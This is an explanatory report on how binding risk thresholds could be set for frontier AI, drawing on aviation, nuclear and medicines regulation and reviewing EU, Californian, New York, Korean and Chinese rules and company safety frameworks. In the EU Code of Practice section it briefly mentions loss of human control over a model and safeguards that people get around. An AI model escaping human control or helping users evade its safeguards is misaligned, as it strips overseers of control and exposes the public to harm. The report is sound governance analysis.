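# Setting binding risk thresholds for AI systems and the evidence needed to define them

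## What a risk threshold is and what makes it binding

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity is not allowed or must change. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial and workplace safety, has one for chemical plants and similar sites. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at once at a major site as intolerable if analysts estimate its frequency at more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

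Engineers can estimate how often a storage tank will explode, but no calculation shows that the right limit is 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 500. HSE took its figure from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live close to large industrial installations. After Parliament discussed the risk and the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion but warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

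Governments and AI companies now also use the term "threshold", mostly for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Many of these thresholds are not limits on risk.

### Risk, residual risk and the general form

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses the same definition (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that some management standards define risk more broadly, to include good outcomes as well as bad ones. The narrow definition is the useful one for thresholds, because benefits matter in deciding where to set the limit but are not part of the quantity being limited.

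Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains once safeguards are in place. A limit on the risk the public may face has to apply to residual risk. The AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to reduce residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't give a number for that level. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, finds no major regulatory framework that defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

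A risk threshold with all its parts has this general form:

P(harm of size S or greater within period T) ≤ p

In the HSE criterion, S is 50 deaths in one event, T is one year and p is 1 in 5,000. (HSE strictly limits the yearly frequency, but for events this rare it almost equals the yearly probability.) Without all three, nobody can say whether an estimate passes. The period matters because a site that stays exactly at HSE's limit for 30 years has about a 0.6% chance of such an accident over that time.

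Someone also has to decide what the limit applies to. HSE's criterion applies to each major industrial activity separately, so a hundred independent sites exactly at the limit would together have roughly a 2% chance per year of at least one such accident. A limit for AI could apply to a model, a developer or the whole industry, and the same p would be far stricter for the industry than for a single model.

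Regulators often set several pairs of S and p instead of one. They draw the pairs as a line on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The line slopes downwards because regulators tolerate larger accidents less often. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that such sets of pairs seem much more common in regulation than single values, at least for deaths.

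Another variant limits expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a rocket launch may expose the public to no more than 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties. A 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person meets that limit exactly, and so does a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring a thousand. Expected harm is the same in both cases, which is a serious drawback if people most want to prevent the thousand-casualty accident. The FAA has a separate provision for high-consequence events.

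A risk threshold is one kind of risk acceptance criterion, a rule that an organisation or regulator uses to decide whether an estimated risk is acceptable. Some of these criteria set no limit on risk. The ALARP rule, for example, requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

### Four things that people call thresholds

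People working on AI policy use the term "risk threshold" for four different quantities. Koessler and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used it for levels of model capability. An OECD article on the 2025 AI Action Summit, titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, includes a note that no universally accepted definitions exist.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that determines whether a rule applies to a model. The EU sets it at 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and California at 10²⁶. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, and developers use it as a stand-in for risk. A risk threshold limits likelihood and severity directly, in the form given above. Legislators also write severity figures into definitions of catastrophe, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

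A hypothetical example with invented risk estimates shows how much these differ. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and tests show it can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making and spreading a known pathogen. Analysts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model, without safeguards, contributes to an outbreak killing more than 50 people within a year. The company then filters the model's answers, screens its users and secures the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the estimate falls to 1 in 20,000. Suppose too that a regulator has adopted HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 as its limit.

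| Kind of threshold | What someone compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 × 10²⁶ operations with lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | The rules cover this model |
| Capability | Tested help with pathogens with a set level of ability | Crossed, so safeguards must be in place |
| Risk | A residual 1 in 20,000 a year with a limit of 1 in 5,000 | Below the limit, so release may go ahead |
| Severity figure | The possible death toll with "more than 50" | The outbreak would be a catastrophe; no verdict on the model |

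If better algorithms give the company the same abilities for 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the model falls below both compute lines but is as dangerous as before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, acknowledges that compute lines can miss small models with harmful abilities and include large harmless ones. If the company instead publishes the weights, anyone can strip out the filters. Compute and capability stay the same, but the residual risk rises back towards 1 in 1,000 and exceeds the limit.

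The risk threshold is the only one of the four that takes everything in the story into account, but it is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate the 1 in 20,000. Anyone can count operations, at least roughly, and testers can measure abilities. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

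### Why "more than 50 deaths" is not a risk threshold

HSE and the California legislature settled on nearly the same number of victims. HSE's criterion covers events that kill 50 or more people and gives a frequency for them. State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no probability.

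In the general form, California has fixed S but left T and p open. One developer might estimate the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 million, and each could argue about whether its risk is "material" because no set probability settles the question. The severity figure would not work as a limit by itself. Almost any widely used technology has at least a tiny chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so a rule that allowed no such chance would forbid nearly everything. The figure defines which harms a developer's legal duties cover.

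Even as a measure of severity, California's $1 billion figure needs careful handling. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use it as a reference point for their estimates of the harm that AI adds through cyberattacks. They caution that their estimates sum a year's damage over many attacks, while the legal figure refers to one incident. A thousand frauds of $1 million each would add up to $1 billion, but none would be a catastrophe in the legal sense.

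### Three tests of a binding threshold

A threshold is binding if a public authority has set or adopted it and can enforce it by a penalty, an order or a refusal of permission. One can tell whether a threshold is binding by asking who sets the level, who judges whether an activity has crossed it, and what happens if it has.

The FAA's launch rule sets a binding limit on risk. Operators calculate the risk themselves, but they must use accurate data and statistically valid methods, and they must submit their safety analysis when they apply for a licence. If a launch's risk exceeds the limit, the operator may not begin the flight.

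A company's own policy works very differently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework". The company chose the policy's capability thresholds and can rewrite them. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and its change log shows that it revised the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it aims to have outside experts review its risk reports. When a model crosses one, the company applies the safeguards it has planned. It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but declines to promise them unilaterally, arguing that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. No public authority has a role in this process, and Anthropic writes that third-party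 governance of all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. Each company sets its own levels, so a model can cross one company's line and not another's. In a cybersecurity example from Anterola and colleagues, a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's level, because OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect.

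A voluntary code can promise severe consequences without making them enforceable. Sixteen companies signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), agreeing to define thresholds for intolerable risk and assess whether their models had breached them. The UK Government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. On paper, that is a harsher consequence than a fine. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and each company assesses its own models. The commitments do not empower any authority to stop a signatory that breaks them.

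The risk thresholds under SB 53, a statute, pass only some of the three tests. Large developers, meaning those with a model above the compute line and more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size. The developer defines the thresholds in its framework, assesses its models against them, and may change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes the company's own promise binding. Because a developer can be penalized for missing a strict threshold but not for setting a lax one and meeting it, the law does little to encourage strict thresholds. The compute line does pass all three tests, since the legislature set it and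 it determines who has these duties, but it is not a limit on risk.

A risk threshold can lack force even when a public authority sets it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes its criteria as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, states that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, which covers accidents with many deaths. HSE looks to operators to take low-cost measures voluntarily. Britain's 50-death criterion is therefore a complete risk threshold with little force behind it. California has given some force to thresholds that it did not set. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds for AI, and they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime.

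Developers hold most of the evidence about whether a model exceeds a risk threshold, regardless of who sets it. Accountability measures are duties or practices that let outsiders check an AI system or its developer, such as audits, evaluations, public disclosures and incident reports. California, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

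## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine set theirs

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine all decide how much risk the public may face and can stop a product that poses too much, but they set their limits in different ways. British aviation officials started from an accident rate and divided it up. Nuclear regulators compared the risks of reactors with those of mining, road traffic and other dangers people already live with. Medicines regulators never adopted a general numerical limit and judge each drug separately.

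### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft designers work to a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, or one in a billion. It is easy to mistake this for the permitted rate of all catastrophic failures, but it applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. A failure condition is a state that one or more faults put the aircraft in, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for manufacturers, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority derived it in three steps:

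- It put the probability of a severe accident from any cause at about one in a million per flight-hour.
- It estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, which gave all systems together an allowance of one in 10 million.
- It assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

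The first two inputs were rough estimates, and the third was chosen for convenience. The authority wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failures to stay below one in 10 million per hour, but it was impractical to analyse every hazard to prove this, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the authority had attributed to all causes combined.

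The first step also involved a value judgement. By using the accident rate of the time as its baseline, the authority accepted that aircraft systems could keep causing severe accidents about as often as before.

No manufacturer can directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, because a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many. Engineers instead multiply the failure probabilities of components. In one of the FAA's worked examples, one component fails twice in 100,000 hours and another once in a million. On a flight of 2.5 hours, their failure probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance that both fail is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both component rates are high enough to estimate from tests and service records. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for events that could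 disable both components at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error made on both.

The regulation requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The figure of 10⁻⁹ appears only in the guidance, which does not have the force of law. To have a design certified, the manufacturer must convince the FAA that it meets the regulation. The FAA may accept a calculated result within a factor of three of the limit, but a result below the limit does not by itself show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also denies that the figures are goals for the accident rate, and keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

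Engineers cannot calculate a usable failure probability for some aircraft systems. A complex, highly connected system may have more states than engineers can list, let alone test. For these systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying that the design meets them. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for a probability calculation, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Frontier models resemble these cases more than they resemble a pair of hydraulic pumps, whose failure probability engineers can calculate.

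### Nuclear power and the risks people already run

Britain's nuclear limits began with a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE published a first version in 1988, invited comments, and revised it after a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), explains where each number came from.

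HSE first set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, because that was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE then decided that the limit for a member of the public, from any one large plant, had to be at least ten times lower. That gave 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower boundary HSE chose 1 in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, reasoning that people don't change their ordinary behaviour over a risk that small.

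| Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable unless there are exceptional circumstances |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, and the regulator seldom presses for more |

Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed lowering the upper figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could achieve it. HSE therefore considered feasibility as well as comparisons with other risks when setting the number.

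In this system, people tolerate a risk to gain some benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing it, so "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's separate nuclear regulator since 2014, explains how this works in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). Neither the courts nor ONR has a formula for when a measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, but for high risks ONR starts from a factor of 10. At that factor, an operator would have to pay £5 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm, but could refuse to pay £15 million. This calculation is often unnecessary because ONR first asks whether the operator follows established good practice.

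The legal duty in all three bands is ALARP. The bands are mostly ONR policy, which inspectors use to decide where to focus, but ONR has strong powers to back that policy. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, and breaking its conditions can bring an unlimited fine or a prison sentence. If a plant exceeds the upper limit, ONR considers shutting it down, and lets it continue only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. Even then there are exceptions, because some sites store hazardous material that remains dangerous after a shutdown.

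Accidents with many victims have a separate limit. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at a site that eventually kill 100 or more people. This is 20 times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents with half as many deaths, so it also allows fewer expected deaths. HSE noted in 1992 that people may expect more protection from hazards they particularly dread, such as radiation.

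British politicians have reopened the question of who should choose these numbers. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argued that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard for tolerable risk. It also proposed replacing the "grossly disproportionate" test with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, according to a passage quoted in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon. In a statement to Parliament in March 2026, the government promised an independent expert panel on the tolerability framework.

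ONR plans to update its own framework once the panel reports. Meanwhile, in its consultation on the draft principles, ONR (2026) proposes to call its numerical targets "risk indicators" and to rename the lower boundary a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. For people living off-site, it would also raise that level from a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year to 0.1. The sievert measures radiation dose by its effect on health. The consultation closed in September, and ONR expected the final version in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

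The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined its limits relative to everyday risks. Its 1986 policy statement on safety goals has two numerical objectives for people living near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In a population where accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first objective comes to 1 in 2 million per year.

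A risk that small is impossible to observe around a single plant, so regulators also set limits on events inside the plant. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four older industries, gives US figures of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and 10⁻⁶ for a large release of radioactivity. France's figure for core damage is 10⁻⁵, ten times stricter than the American one for much the same technology. The safety goals behind the US figures are statements of policy, although the paper describes the figures as levels that operators must demonstrate. Koessler and colleagues point out that US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate, and plants must then follow the resulting rules. Their proposal for AI follows the same pattern, with risk thresholds helping to set capability thresholds.

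### Medicines and the decision without a number

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, with evidence that includes controlled trials on patients. If the evidence falls short, the FDA must refuse, even if nobody has proved that the drug is dangerous. But the law doesn't set a maximum probability of death or injury. The FDA's reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, what harm it does, and whether doctors can control that harm. They may approve a cancer drug that kills some patients if the cancer would kill far more, but they would reject a hay fever tablet with the same death rate.

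Thalidomide shows that the acceptable risk of a drug depends on its use. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to clear it as a sedative because she found the maker's safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. At the time, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. In 1962, Congress required companies to get explicit approval and prove that their drugs worked. In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict conditions that included pregnancy tests and contraception. The drug could still cause the same birth defects. A limit on residual risk could have accounted for the new safeguards, but not for how much more leprosy patients had to gain from the drug than people who wanted a sedative.

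The FDA has to make these decisions knowing little about rare harms. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). A drug that kills 1 user in 10,000 could easily pass such a trial and then kill 100 of its first million users. Regulators therefore collect reports after approval and can restrict a drug or take it off the market. This would work much less well for an AI model whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies.

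When reviewers judge drugs case by case, a company can't calculate in advance whether its drug will pass, and outsiders can't easily check whether reviewers treat similar drugs alike. A numerical limit helps with both problems, but it can't account for benefits that differ from one product to the next.

### What these regulators had and what exists for AI

Behrens and Özcan find the same division of labour in every older industry they study. Government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check. The agencies could set these limits because they had some way of measuring risk, a defined use to assess, a mandate to make the value judgement, and the power to refuse approval. Some of these conditions hold for AI systems built for one task, and fewer hold for frontier models.

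| | Aviation, nuclear power and medicine | Narrow AI systems | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to measure risk | Accident records, component failure rates or patient trials | Often, by testing on the intended task | Tests of ability, but little accident data and no components with known failure rates |
| A defined use | Yes | Yes | No |
| A body entitled to judge what is acceptable | Yes | In sectors that already have a regulator | Legislatures could appoint one, but California leaves the level to developers |
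| Power to refuse | Yes | Where the law already requires approval | No approval needed before release under California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act |

How well narrow AI systems meet the conditions for a binding threshold depends largely on the sector. A program that looks for tumours in X-ray images is in a favourable position because its developer can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses, doctors use it for one purpose, and the FDA can keep it off the US market as an unapproved medical device. A program that ranks job applicants also has a defined use, but US employers generally don't need a regulator's permission to use one.

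Defining the use of a frontier model is much harder. Standard risk management begins by defining what a system is for, who will use it and under what conditions. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and were written for narrow systems. What a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. A developer therefore has to anticipate misuse as well as intended use, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for doing so immature.

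A mandate is easier to supply than a measurement, because a legislature can create one. HSE held that society could decide whether to run a major risk only "by public discussion and through our representative institutions", and not by leaving the decision to experts alone. In Britain that took two public inquiries and a published draft, and the argument continues.

### The dispute over the analogy

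The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers and researchers at the 2025 AI Action Summit to discuss the comparison. The OECD article on the summit reports their discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants objected that frontier models are new and constantly changing, with few past incidents to learn from, and are general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

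The reply is convincing as far as choosing a limit goes. HSE's three main figures came from deaths at work, on the roads and at home, not from reactor accidents, and the US safety goals also start from everyday risks. A legislature could choose a limit for frontier models in the same way, without any data on AI accidents.

Data matter more when a regulator has to check whether a plant meets the limit, but here too the nuclear regulators had limited data. In 1988 HSE estimated the chance that plant failures would cause an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year. After allowing for causes it could not quantify, it concluded that the true figure lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. By 1992 better methods covered many of those causes, but HSE still had too few past cases to estimate how often operators would badly misunderstand the state of a plant, as they did at Three Mile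 Island. It judged that good design could keep such factors from raising the probability of a large release by as much as tenfold.

HSE could defend that factor of ten because its calculation was detailed except for the human element. A reactor has separate protection systems, engineers have failure rates for many of their parts, and several systems usually have to fail before anyone outside is in danger. For a frontier model, nearly all of the calculation would be missing, so a regulator would have no comparable basis for choosing a factor of ten over a factor of a thousand.

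The reply also doesn't address the fact that frontier models are general-purpose. A nuclear regulator judges a plant that makes electricity, and the FDA judges a drug for a particular disease. Whoever approved a frontier model would have to weigh, in a single decision, its value to students and programmers against the help it might give someone making a pathogen.

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, doesn't apply its risk framework to security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans and acts in ways that do not suit numerical estimates. It relies instead on a qualitative assessment of the threats, the vulnerability of possible targets and the harm an attack could do. Many of the harms people fear from frontier models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, also involve such an adversary. Citing the nuclear bands as a precedent for a numerical limit on those harms therefore extends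 them to a kind of risk for which ONR does not use them.

Behrens and Özcan draw on several industries because they accept that no single one resembles advanced AI in every important respect. They borrow from these industries now mainly because risk thresholds have often come late. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. If regulators wait until frontier models have an accident record as informative as aviation's, that record may include accidents that a threshold should have prevented.

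## What current AI rules require and what they leave to developers

The EU, several US states, South Korea and China have all adopted laws for AI developers without waiting for an accident record. None of these laws sets a maximum probability for a harm of a given size. They mostly specify which systems they cover and what developers must do and disclose.

| Rules | What the authorities fix | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
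|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The uses covered and the steps of risk management | The provider |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A compute line of 10²⁵ operations and the duties above it | The provider, though the European Commission can challenge its reasoning |
| California's SB 53 | A compute line of 10²⁶ operations, a revenue line and the harms that count as catastrophic | The developer |
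| New York and Illinois laws | Duties similar to California's | The developer |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A compute line of 10²⁶ operations and the duties above it | The developer |
| China's rules for public chatbots | Pass rates for a model's answers | The state, but only for the content of the answers |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on its use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit or controlling a safety function in a machine. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and add safeguards against those that remain. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify who decides. In practice, the provider makes this judgment first, because it runs the risk management process and,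 for most of the listed uses, certifies its own compliance.

The Act requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but providers define these thresholds themselves. If one company allows its hiring program to wrongly reject 1 in 50 qualified applicants and a competitor allows 1 in 10, each can test its program against its own figure and pass. A national authority could still investigate either program and order the company to remove a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the program met the Act's other requirements. But the program would already be on the market, and the authority would have no numerical threshold to apply.

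Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm to the public or the EU market caused by the abilities of the most advanced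 models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so it is even less specific than California's.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act doesn't specify how far providers must reduce the risk, so the Commission has no stated level of risk to apply.

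### How the EU's Code of Practice decides whether a risk is acceptable

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a code that independent experts drafted, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025). Signing it is voluntary (Meta declined in 2025), and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter is the closest the EU's rules come to forbidding the release of a model that is too dangerous. A company that has signed goes through these steps:

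1. It identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. Under Measure 4.1, it defines "systemic risk tiers" for each of these risks. The tiers must be measurable and expressed in terms of what a model can do, though the company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached.
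3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justifies that method.
4. It applies the tiers with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around.
5. Under Measure 4.2, it goes ahead with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

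The tiers have to be measurable, but the acceptable level of risk does not. The hypothetical company described earlier has a model that can help a biology undergraduate make a known pathogen, with a residual risk of 1 in 20,000 a year. The company might define one tier for explaining textbook biology, a higher one for guiding an undergraduate, and a top one for helping specialists design new pathogens. Its model has reached the middle tier, so the company lists the safeguards for that tier, argues that they are strong enough, and releases the model.

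The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of a risk, but it accepts a qualitative estimate, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. A developer never has to publish, or even calculate, a probability such as 1 in 20,000. If a developer called a risk of 1 in 500 "unlikely" and found it acceptable, the European Commission's AI Office could challenge the reasoning but could not point to a limit that the developer had exceeded.

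Under the three tests for a binding threshold, the company sets the level and makes the first judgement, while a public authority can enforce the consequence. Before release, the company must send the AI Office a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how it made the decision. It must also provide its full, unredacted safety framework, including estimates of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Officials who read many of these justifications will learn a lot about what risks companies accept, which would be useful if the EU ever wanted to set a level itself.

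### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and report how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. The law does not set a level of risk above which a model cannot be released.

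*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to collect the information a later law would need. The report says that SB 53 should not be the final policy.

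The statutory definition of catastrophe has also had limited influence on companies' own policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its main policy for the most severe dangers, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document.

New York came closer to banning the release of dangerous models. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban. The original text did not specify what probability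 of critical harm was unreasonable. A court would have had to decide whether, for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people was unreasonable, and the developer could not have known the answer in advance.

Illinois has also adopted a framework that the Carnegie report describes as similar to and inspired by SB 53. In all three states, therefore, developers choose how much risk to accept, and the state focuses on what they disclose.

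### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the European and Californian laws. Developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system to monitor safety incidents. The Act sets no limit on the risk that remains.

China has measurable limits, but they cover which questions a chatbot answers and whether its answers are acceptable. Before launching a public chatbot capable of influencing opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and file the results with the authorities. In 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published numerical criteria for these assessments. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample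 of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

A public authority can enforce these limits by keeping a product off the market, so they are about as close to binding as any number in AI regulation. But they limit the share of unacceptable answers, and many of the prohibited kinds are political. Each unacceptable answer counts the same, however much harm it could do. A model could pass with 95% acceptable answers and still give a competent user dangerous help with a pathogen, and a model that failed might never endanger anyone. The Chinese criteria do show that a state can apply a numerical limit to a general-purpose model when officials can count what they are limiting.

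### What companies' own frameworks promise

The American laws and the EU's Code both rely on frameworks that companies write for themselves, so the quality of those frameworks matters a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published following the 2024 Seoul summit. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

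Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would still score only 54%. It would score 75% on governance, such as audits and decision-making roles, and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, its lowest score. The paper suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some of the methods for analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet.

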